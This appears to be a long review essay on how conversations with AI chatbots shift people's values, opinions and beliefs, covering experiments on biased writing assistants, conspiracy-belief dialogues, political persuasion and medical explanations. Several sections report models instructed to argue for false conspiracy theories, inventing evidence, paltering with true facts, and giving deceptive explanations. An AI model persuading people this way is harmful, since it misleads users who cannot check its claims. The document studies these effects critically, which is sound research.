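In Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the chatbots had no position to argue for. The study comes closer than the others to measuring weights directly, because the researchers asked people what mattered to them as well as what they thought. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one after another. In one, a man must choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner wants to live. After writing advice on each dilemma, people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much priority each person gave to personal aims, such as achievement and independence, over social ones, such as security and care for others.

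For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of the participants first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other participants read a fixed text, based on the three models' output, that laid out the considerations in the dilemma.

On a questionnaire with six-point answers, people who had talked to a model moved 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) further towards personal aims than those who had read the text. The change was similar for all three models and came mainly from people giving success and status a higher priority. Their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms, but it fell relative to their other priorities. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference between the groups had practically disappeared.

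The models might share a leaning towards personal ambition, which would explain the agreement between them. But talking at length about a decision may have the same effect with any partner. Rahman and colleagues had no group that discussed the dilemma with a person or wrote about it alone, so they can't separate these possibilities. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the text. The researchers didn't score which choice people recommended, so a change in values may not have changed any advice.

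People's advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with the messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The difference was five to seven percentage points. Most of the overlap was in single words, so people were picking up terms and ideas from their conversations and putting them into their own sentences.

Such a brief shift after one conversation of up to ten minutes may matter little, but none of these experiments followed people who ask a chatbot about such things every week.

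### Writing with someone else's suggestions

People easily pick up a chatbot's words when it offers to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those without the assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, they also leaned further towards its side.

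Some members of that team later tested more topics and asked how to prevent the effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. One question was whether the death penalty should be illegal. When a participant typed "In my view", the assistant might add that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without it. About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

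Half a point is much more than the 0.1-point difference between GPT-4o's default summaries and Wikipedia. But the researchers deliberately made this assistant one-sided, and it argued about the same question they asked people afterwards, so the act of writing doesn't account for the whole difference. A better comparison comes from within the study, where the same suggestions influenced people less as ordinary text than when they came from the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the effect comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing.

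Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's position. They may have written the same idea in their own words, or kept thinking about the argument they had rejected. Either way, an argument that appears as soon as someone starts a sentence may replace whatever she would have thought of next.

Mor Naaman, an information scientist who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing the votes of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The experiments measured opinions just after people had written with a deliberately biased assistant, so they don't show that an ordinary assistant could change that many votes.

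Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced its influence. However, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases in a medical task (*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*).

A warning is easier to act on in the medical task than in the writing task. Someone warned that a medical AI makes mistakes can look harder at the case and find one. But when someone warned that a writing assistant is biased looks at the sentence about cruel and unusual punishment, she finds a respectable argument. The warning doesn't tell her how much weight she would have given that argument if she had never seen it, which she would need to know to correct for the bias.

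A warning should counter conclusions drawn from omissions better than it counters the effect of emphasis. The children explored more when they knew that the lesson was unfinished, and an adult who knows that a source is one-sided has less reason to think that it has covered everything. The failure of the warnings therefore suggests that the assistant influenced people more through emphasis than through omission. This conclusion is tentative, because people who find the suggestions balanced may also disbelieve the warning.

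### Whose explanation is it?

Research on tutoring recommends that learners produce their own explanations. The participants in these experiments wrote most or all of their own text, yet they adopted more of someone else's opinion than people who only read the suggestions.

Both findings may occur because people tend to retain ideas they have worked on. A student who writes out why the 3 multiplies both terms retains a correct principle, because there is only one right answer and she can check hers by trying a number. Someone who writes out why the death penalty is wrong, starting from a reason the assistant supplied, retains that reason, but nothing in the task would show her that she might have started from a different one. Rahman and colleagues mention older research in which people who had shaped a message about a subject later remembered and judged it in line with what they had written.

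Self-explanation is therefore a poor defence against framing. If the reader of the Seattle answer writes a good account of why the mechanics' refusal mattered, she will understand the wage dispute better and may be able to predict how another strike would spread. But she will also have spent ten more minutes thinking about wages and none about how the city coped, so she will probably give wages even more weight than she did after reading the answer.

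When someone writes and what they write about seem to matter. Science News reports that Naaman turns to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts, so that he knows the first idea was his. Writing first also worked best for the high-school biology students, although that study measured learning, not opinion. No experiment described here tested whether writing first protects people from a biased assistant. Researchers could easily test this by letting some people finish a paragraph before the suggestions start.

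A person who has never heard of the Seattle strike can't write down its causes before asking a chatbot, but she can list what she would want to know before judging any strike, such as what the workers were paid, what they had been offered, who got hurt and how people ate. The list takes two minutes. If the chatbot's answer then leaves out how people ate, she can ask about it, when she might otherwise have assumed that they went hungry.

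## Changing beliefs through evidence in conversation

Suppose a man believes the Moon landings were faked, because the American flag seems to wave in the film although the Moon has no wind. A chatbot tells him that the flag hung from a horizontal rod and swung because the astronauts were twisting the pole into the ground. He decides he was probably wrong. On an opinion scale, this change would look like one caused by the framing of a neutral summary, but he changed his mind because he learned a relevant fact.

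Whether his understanding has improved depends partly on whether an invented fact would have convinced him just as well, and partly on what he makes of the next claim he hears, such as that the photographs must be fake because they show no stars. He may look for an ordinary explanation first if he learned something general from the flag, but he will have to ask the chatbot again if he only took its word. In this case, the astronauts set their cameras for brightly lit ground, and stars are too faint to show up at those settings. Many experiments have measured how far conversations with AI change people's beliefs, but few have measured either of these.

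### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by needs that evidence can't satisfy, such as the need for control or to feel unique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the simpler idea that believers had rarely heard a good answer to their own reasons. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with the model, about eight minutes in all. The model had been given their reasons and told to persuade them that the theory was false. The others talked with it about something unrelated.

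In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group (1.15 SD), and in the second by 12.3 points more. After the first experiment's conversations, 27% of those who had discussed their theory no longer leaned towards it, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months and found no significant return to the old belief. A professional fact-checker reviewed claims the model had made and rated 99.2% of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

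The journal *Science* later attached a warning to the paper because the researchers had screened participants inconsistently, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had found the problem themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months, though some exact figures in the original paper may change slightly.

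Later experiments tested whether the evidence caused the effect. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation across 1,297 people. The effect disappeared when the model tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence, according to Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. The conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, according to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

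Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, complicate this account slightly. They studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 American election. One version of the AI tailored its arguments to people's information and another to their values. The two versions did not differ significantly in effect, and both did better than a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Because both versions also checked people's claims against the facts, the experiment doesn't show that an appeal to values can replace evidence.

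Conspiracy theories about very recent events are a harder case because few facts are available. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman for days. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run within two weeks of that attack and another run about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the AI lowered belief in the theories by about 7 points more than a chat about cats and dogs, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of 15 checked facts.

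In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories, and more often pointed out how little anyone knew or asked what evidence would count for or against the person's suspicion. That is a good way to reason about any sudden event, and it may be why the conversation changed beliefs more than the list did. The model could also answer each person's own suspicions, which a fixed list can't do.

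### What makes a model persuasive about politics

Most political questions can't be settled by a single fact. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and measured people's agreement with that side on a 100-point scale.

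Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The change was less stable than in the conspiracy experiments, perhaps because people keep hearing the other side of a political issue.

The researchers also varied the models' instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling the model to recast the issue in terms of the person's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. Special training could help more, with open models (those anyone can download and modify) gaining 2.3 points when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at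 each turn.

Most of what made the models more persuasive also made them present more claims as facts, true or not. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims directly, so other features of the conversations may have contributed.

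Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation had about six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

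Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were a by-product of making so many claims. Once they took the total number of claims into account, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive. The second test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

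The same result could also mean, less comfortingly, that people didn't notice the false claims. If they had, conversations full of false claims should have been less persuasive, and there is little sign that they were. The experiments measured only agreement, so they can't show whether anyone could restate the argument afterwards or name a good reply to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the models more persuasive.

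### The same method with bad evidence

Testing whether only good evidence changes people's beliefs requires giving them bad evidence too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A check rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

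| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after it argued against (points) | Belief after it argued for (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the AI talked people into theories about as easily as it talked them out of them. People rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them, and rated the AI as no more biased when it argued in favour. In the first experiment, however, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. When the AI argued against their theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

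Telling the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it wouldn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard version. So people seem to respond sensibly to the apparent strength of a case. When the model couldn't invent evidence, its case for a false theory was weaker and people believed it less, but they couldn't recognise invented evidence when they saw it.

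Accurate evidence still moved them 4.6 points in what was usually the wrong direction. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a certain kind of suspicious detail, such as a missing document, turns up in 60% of real plots and 20% of innocent events. Someone who is undecided and happens upon one should raise her belief from 50% to 75%, because

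0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

Now suppose an AI searches for ten such details, each independent of the others, and reports one that it finds. It will almost always find one in a real plot. In an innocent event, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If all she learns is that it found one, her belief should rise only to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.89) = 0.53

The detail is true in both cases, but in the second it gives her almost no evidence. She can know that only if she knows how hard the AI searched.

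In a fourth experiment, the researchers gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

An AI can also mislead people with a much shorter explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave a verdict, right or wrong, and people could change their rating. Some people also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

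A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, perhaps partly because honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves less to change.

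Danry and colleagues then looked at logical validity, meaning whether the verdict would have to be right if the explanation were true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, the headline wouldn't follow. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanations were logically invalid than when they were valid, but validity made no reliable difference for true headlines.

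This suggests that some readers check whether a reason supports its conclusion, but the evidence is thin. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the logical and illogical ones belonged to different headlines, and some headlines may have been harder to believe. The trivia half of the experiment also has a mislabeled published example, which treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

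Checking an argument's logic also doesn't reveal whether a premise is made up. A valid argument can start from a document that doesn't exist, and checking that the document exists requires a source outside the conversation. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably better at resisting the deceptive explanations.

The tone of an AI's answer can affect how far it moves people's beliefs, even when the evidence stays the same. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's answer. The researchers varied the answers' level of detail and rewrote them to sound hesitant, neutral or confident without changing the content. Neutral answers moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position, confident answers 13.2 and hesitant answers 10.6. More detailed answers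 also moved people further.

On factual claims, the AI was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. On opinions, the AI supported the person's view as often as it opposed it, yet agreement with the AI still rose from 50% to 65%. People gave weight to a confident tone even though, in this experiment, it carried no information about whether the AI was right. The study can't show whether people would have resisted detailed but false answers.

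### Judging the next claim

Some of the conspiracy experiments also measured beliefs that the conversation hadn't covered. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after people discussed one theory. In the 2026 experiments, talking someone into one theory also raised their belief in other theories. A general rise or fall in suspicion would produce both results, so the 2024 result doesn't necessarily mean that people had learned to weigh evidence better.

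Costello, Rabb and colleagues also followed up with participants after new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities found a second gunman hiding on his property. Among the 270 believers who returned, those who had talked to the AI about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden. The later follow-up, after a shooting at a church in Michigan, was larger, with 872 people, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. In that study, the earlier conversation about Kirk's assassination made no detectable difference (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). The two attempts on Trump were also much more alike than Kirk's assassination and the church shooting.

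A drop in belief also isn't always an improvement. One of the general questions in the Kirk follow-up was whether governments conceal their role in harming their own citizens. Some have done so. For example, the United States Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee untreated for syphilis for decades and misled them about it. A person who has learned to judge such claims should believe the documented ones and doubt the rest, so a test of this skill should include both kinds of claim.

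Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, and immediately afterwards judged new ones without it. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. On the new items, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

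The researchers conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation. The experiment can't establish that, because it had no group that practised without the AI. People may have grown tired or bored, and 38 of the original 105 dropped out or failed attention checks. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the AI appeared, fell by 6.8 points over the month, but that change could be due to chance. Still, after three rounds of hearing why items were real or fake, people showed no sign of having become better at telling them apart.

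The table shows which experiments could detect more than agreement.

| Experiments | Compared good evidence with bad? | Tested other claims without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | No | Belief in other conspiracy theories |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | No | Belief about later events |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Only indirectly | No |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Yes | Belief in other conspiracy theories |
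| Danry and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues | No | No |
| Rani and colleagues | No | Yes, with real and fake items |

### Is it enough that the evidence was true?

People who defend persuasion by evidence can say that this standard is too high, since nobody expects encyclopedia readers to detect a forged entry before believing a real one. The believers in the 2024 experiments gave their reasons, heard accurate replies and held beliefs closer to the truth for at least two months. They were responding to reasons, since persuasion without evidence didn't work. When the AI did mislead people, a second conversation that corrected its false claims reduced their belief to below its starting level.

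Critics can accept all of that and still object that people's own judgement did little to produce the good result. The model argued for the truth because the researchers told it to, and when they told it to argue for falsehoods, it persuaded people about as much. Even the successful corrections fit this view, because people may have believed whichever conversation came last. Editors and rival reference works also help protect an encyclopedia's readers, but someone alone with a chatbot may have no other source to check it against. The objection matters even more when people have to judge the models, as in proposals to have two AIs debate before a human judge.

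The defence is convincing about accuracy. If a chatbot is reliable, it is good that people with false beliefs listen to it. But the experiments don't show that people become better at judging the next claim, and the experiments that used bad evidence give good reason to doubt that they do.

Some evidence also leaves a person less dependent on whoever supplied it. The man who doubted the Moon landings can go back to the photographs and see that the top edge of the flag stays straight. If the chatbot had instead told him that a secret report had settled the matter, he would have had nothing to check.

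## Explanations of right and wrong advice, and the errors people keep

The man who doubted the Moon landings could go back to the photographs, but a medical student who asks a chatbot which drug a patient needs often has no similar evidence to check. She has to decide whether to follow the recommendation, which may come with reasons, before anyone knows how the patient will do.

Early tests were discouraging for the idea that explanations help people by exposing the bad reasons behind bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged beer reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. When the AI explained its top answer, they did better if the answer was right and worse if it was wrong. Overall, they did not do significantly better with explanations than when they were shown only how confident the AI was.

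### Choosing among five drugs

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the gain and the loss with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 questions from an exam question bank, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and asked for the best of five drugs, although the paper calls these decisions diagnoses.

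One patient was a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack and whose triglycerides, a type of blood fat, were more than three times the recommended limit. Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. Half saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw GPT-4o's reasons. For this patient, GPT-4o favoured atorvastatin as a standard first choice after a heart attack and explained why fenofibrate came second. The researchers paid students more for putting more points on the correct drug.

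GPT-4o was right on 73% of the questions. When it was right, students who saw only the recommendation put 87.4% of their points on the correct drug, and those who also saw reasons put 93.7%. When it was wrong, the figures were 14.3% and 9.4%. Explanations therefore added 6.3 points after good advice and cost 4.9 points after bad advice. The average gain is

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

A less accurate AI would bring a smaller gain. If the two effects stayed the same, the gain would vanish at the accuracy p where

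p × 6.3 = (1 − p) × 4.9, so p = 4.9 ÷ 11.2 = 0.44

An AI that was right more than 44% of the time would then do more good than harm by explaining its advice. This threshold is low because it only compares advice with reasons to the same advice without them. If the AI was right 44% of the time, students who saw only its recommendations would put about 46% of their points on the correct drug. They got 62% right on a similar set of questions without any AI, so they would do better to ignore it. An AI that was right 95% of the time would gain students 5.7 points by explaining its advice. The effects probably wouldn't stay the same at either extreme, because people who noticed that an AI was usually wrong would give its reasons less weight.

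The figures are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points, which would put the break-even accuracy between 23% and 56%. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, has the same table of results, but its abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, while its text gives 6.0 and 4.4. With the abstract's figures, the break-even accuracy would be 52%. In all versions, explanations helped after good advice, hurt after bad advice and helped on balance.

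The students' first answers show where the gain and the loss came from. The table gives the average share of points on the correct drug. The figures from before the advice come from the earlier version.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Before the advice | After the recommendation alone | After the recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
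| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Students who had chosen the right drug and then got wrong advice from GPT-4o kept 21% of their points on the right drug if they read its argument, compared with 36% if they saw no argument. The argument should have helped these students reject the advice, because they knew enough to answer the question and could compare GPT-4o's reasoning with their own. In the terms used here, they adopted the explanation without seeing where it failed.

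The same row also shows that the bare recommendation caused most of the harm. It took students from about 80% to 36%, and adding reasons lowered that by another 14 points. When a student was wrong and GPT-4o was right, the bare recommendation likewise produced most of the improvement. So the explanations strengthened an influence that was already strong.

Khanna and colleagues' measure of over-reliance supports this reading. Suppose a student gives a drug a 30% chance, and an AI that is right 73% of the time recommends it. If the AI's errors fall equally on the other four drugs, she should raise her estimate to 82% by Bayes' theorem. If she raises it to 90% instead, she is treating the AI as if it were right 84% of the time. By this measure, students who read reasons treated GPT-4o as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Students who saw no reasons already treated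 it as 84% and 76% accurate, so the reasons account for only three or four points of the excess over 73% that Khanna and colleagues stress.

GPT-4o gave half of the students percentages, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate, and the other half a single drug. Explanations of wrong advice lowered scores by 6.6 points in the first group and 3.1 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is therefore too weak to support Khanna and colleagues' conclusion that explanations turn stated doubt into false certainty. Percentages seem to have helped a little, since the students who saw them did better after wrong advice than those who saw a single drug, both with explanations (11.6% against 7.3%) and without them (18.2% against 10.4%).

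Khanna and colleagues also propose giving explanations only to weaker students. They estimate that this would gain 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining to everyone, but they appear to have calculated the 4.7 over the weaker half alone. If the stronger half gets no explanations and therefore gains nothing, the average gain over all students is about 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.3. Stronger students who were unsure of their answers did lose 12.4 points when explanations came with wrong advice, but this figure comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

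### Equally convincing reasons

Khanna and colleagues argue that the students didn't notice the bad explanations because these were just as convincing as the good ones. A language model generates its reasons from the question, with no check on whether its answer is right, so its case for the wrong drug can be as fluent as its case for the right one. Readers still treat a good argument as a sign of a correct answer.

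That habit works better between people. Khanna and colleagues cite experiments by Graeber and colleagues (2024) in which people explained their answers to one another. The explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones, partly because people who were right tended to give richer explanations.

Khanna and colleagues express the idea by adding a factor to Bayes' theorem. The factor multiplies the weight of the AI's recommendation, and it is larger when the explanation seems better to the reader. For example, a student might give her own choice a 60% chance and the AI's drug a 10% chance, and a persuasive explanation might double the weight she gives the recommendation.

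| | Before the advice | Recommendation alone | Recommendation counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's drug | 10% | 55% | 71% |
| Her own choice | 60% | 30% | 20% |

If the AI is right, the explanation has raised the probability she gives the correct drug from 55% to 71%, but if she was right, it has lowered that probability from 30% to 20%. She reasons the same way in both cases, and these changes are close to those the researchers observed. However, the model assumes that explanations of right and wrong advice are equally good, and the students' choices are only indirect evidence for this.

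On this account, people who know more about the subject should be harder to mislead, because they can judge an explanation by more than its fluency. A study of skin diagnosis by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared lay people with experienced primary-care doctors. A language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. By the arithmetic used above, the AI would have to be right more than about 62% of the time for the explanations to improve lay people's accuracy overall.

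The doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. But HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they did best when they saw the AI's prediction with no explanation. It also reports that people often found vague or generic rationales more convincing than specific ones. A vague rationale may be harder to reject because it contains little that could be wrong.

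The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment fall between these two groups. Wrong explanations misled them despite their years of training. Training may protect people only on questions they could answer confidently anyway.

The result was worse for beginners in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), where misleading AI explanations significantly lowered medical students' accuracy and correct ones brought no significant improvement. The study randomly divided 111 students into three groups and gave them 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, one group worked without AI, one received correct explanations and one received plausible but misleading explanations.

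If the groups were equal in size, each had only 37 students, so the trial could have missed a useful gain. It would still be odd for correct explanations to help so little compared with no AI at all. Beginners may not have followed the correct explanations well enough to use them, as the tutoring research would predict for material above a student's level. But that doesn't fully account for the result, because the misleading explanations did affect the same kind of reader. A reader can pick up an argument's conclusion without following the argument, and this should be true whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

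Averages over many experiments hide these opposing effects. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. We would expect an average effect near zero if explanations help after good advice and hurt about as much after bad advice. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that explanations have no effect.

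### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations can make people better at rejecting wrong advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this happens when an explanation lets the reader verify the answer, and rarely otherwise. Its best example is a maze task like the one Vasconcelos and colleagues used. A person has to decide whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes or no and highlights a route.

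Suppose that solving a maze takes a minute, following a highlighted route takes ten seconds, and the AI is right about 80% of the mazes. Without the route, a person can spend a minute on every maze, or accept the AI's answers and get a fifth of them wrong. With the route, she can check each one and solve only the mazes where the route runs into a wall. That takes her

10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds

per maze on average, and she makes no mistakes. More generally, if c is the cost of checking, s the cost of solving and p the AI's accuracy, then checking first saves effort whenever

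c < p × s

She and the AI can do better together than either can alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does. Checking the highlighted route is less useful for showing that a maze has no exit. A broken route doesn't prove that there is none, and when the AI answers that there is no exit, it has no route to highlight.

The student who solved 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 is in a similar position. If a chatbot tells her that x is 17, she can put 17 back into both sides and get 39 each time, which is much quicker than solving the equation. The medical students were worse off. They could see at a glance that GPT-4o had copied the man's triglycerides correctly from the case notes. But the exam question itself was whether a statin should come before a fibrate for this man, so checking the argument took about as much work as answering the question.

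The details in an explanation can be reassuring without being useful, because the easiest parts to check are often those a model rarely gets wrong. A reader who confirms three of them may feel that she has tested the conclusion.

Fok and Weld reviewed earlier studies covering 29 decision tasks, from predicting flat prices to detecting fake reviews. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendations and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

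The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of opinion. Their test is also demanding, because an explanation can be useful without making the person and the AI together better than the stronger of the two alone. Khanna and colleagues' students gained 3.3 points from explanations but would still fail the test, since they put about 71% of their points on the correct drug while GPT-4o alone was right 73% of the time.

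Their view implies that it hardly matters whether an explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer. A highlighted route is just as useful if the AI found it by luck. Many methods in explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable) instead show which features of a case weighed most in the decision. This could help an engineer find a fault in the system, but it doesn't show a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia.

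An explanation should sometimes at least help a person notice that something is wrong. The University of Michigan describes an experiment in which biased AI models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Accuracy did not recover even when the models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could have rejected these reasons without working out the diagnosis, but easy checks like this only help people who make them and can recognize a bad reason.

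### What only the person knows

A reader may also know something that the AI doesn't, such as how a patient behaved in the consulting room. An explanation that leaves out this fact can be correct at every step and still lead to the wrong decision.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people neglect their own unique knowledge. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For each candidate, people made a decision alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. They earned a small payment for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others watched a short or a long version of its reasoning trace appear word by word.

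In the first 20 rounds, both the person and the AI had each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, people also saw a personality rating, which they knew the AI didn't have. Personality mattered most, because the researchers had generated the correct answers with a formula that weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality at 1.5.

| | No reasoning shown | Short trace | Long trace |
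|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once people had the rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People sensibly relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did. But those who had seen its reasoning trace relied on it more than those who hadn't, and they benefited less from the extra information. The length of the trace made little difference. Everyone had already made a decision alone, so people weren't simply using the trace to avoid thinking about the candidate.

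The last row of the table probably overstates the problem. Chen and colleagues say that the traces made people slightly more accurate in the early rounds, when following the AI was a good idea. People who start higher have less room to improve, so some of the two- or three-point difference may reflect a better start. The higher agreement with the AI in the later rounds is firmer evidence that the traces led people to follow it when they should have trusted themselves, but that effect is only about four percentage points in a simplified task.

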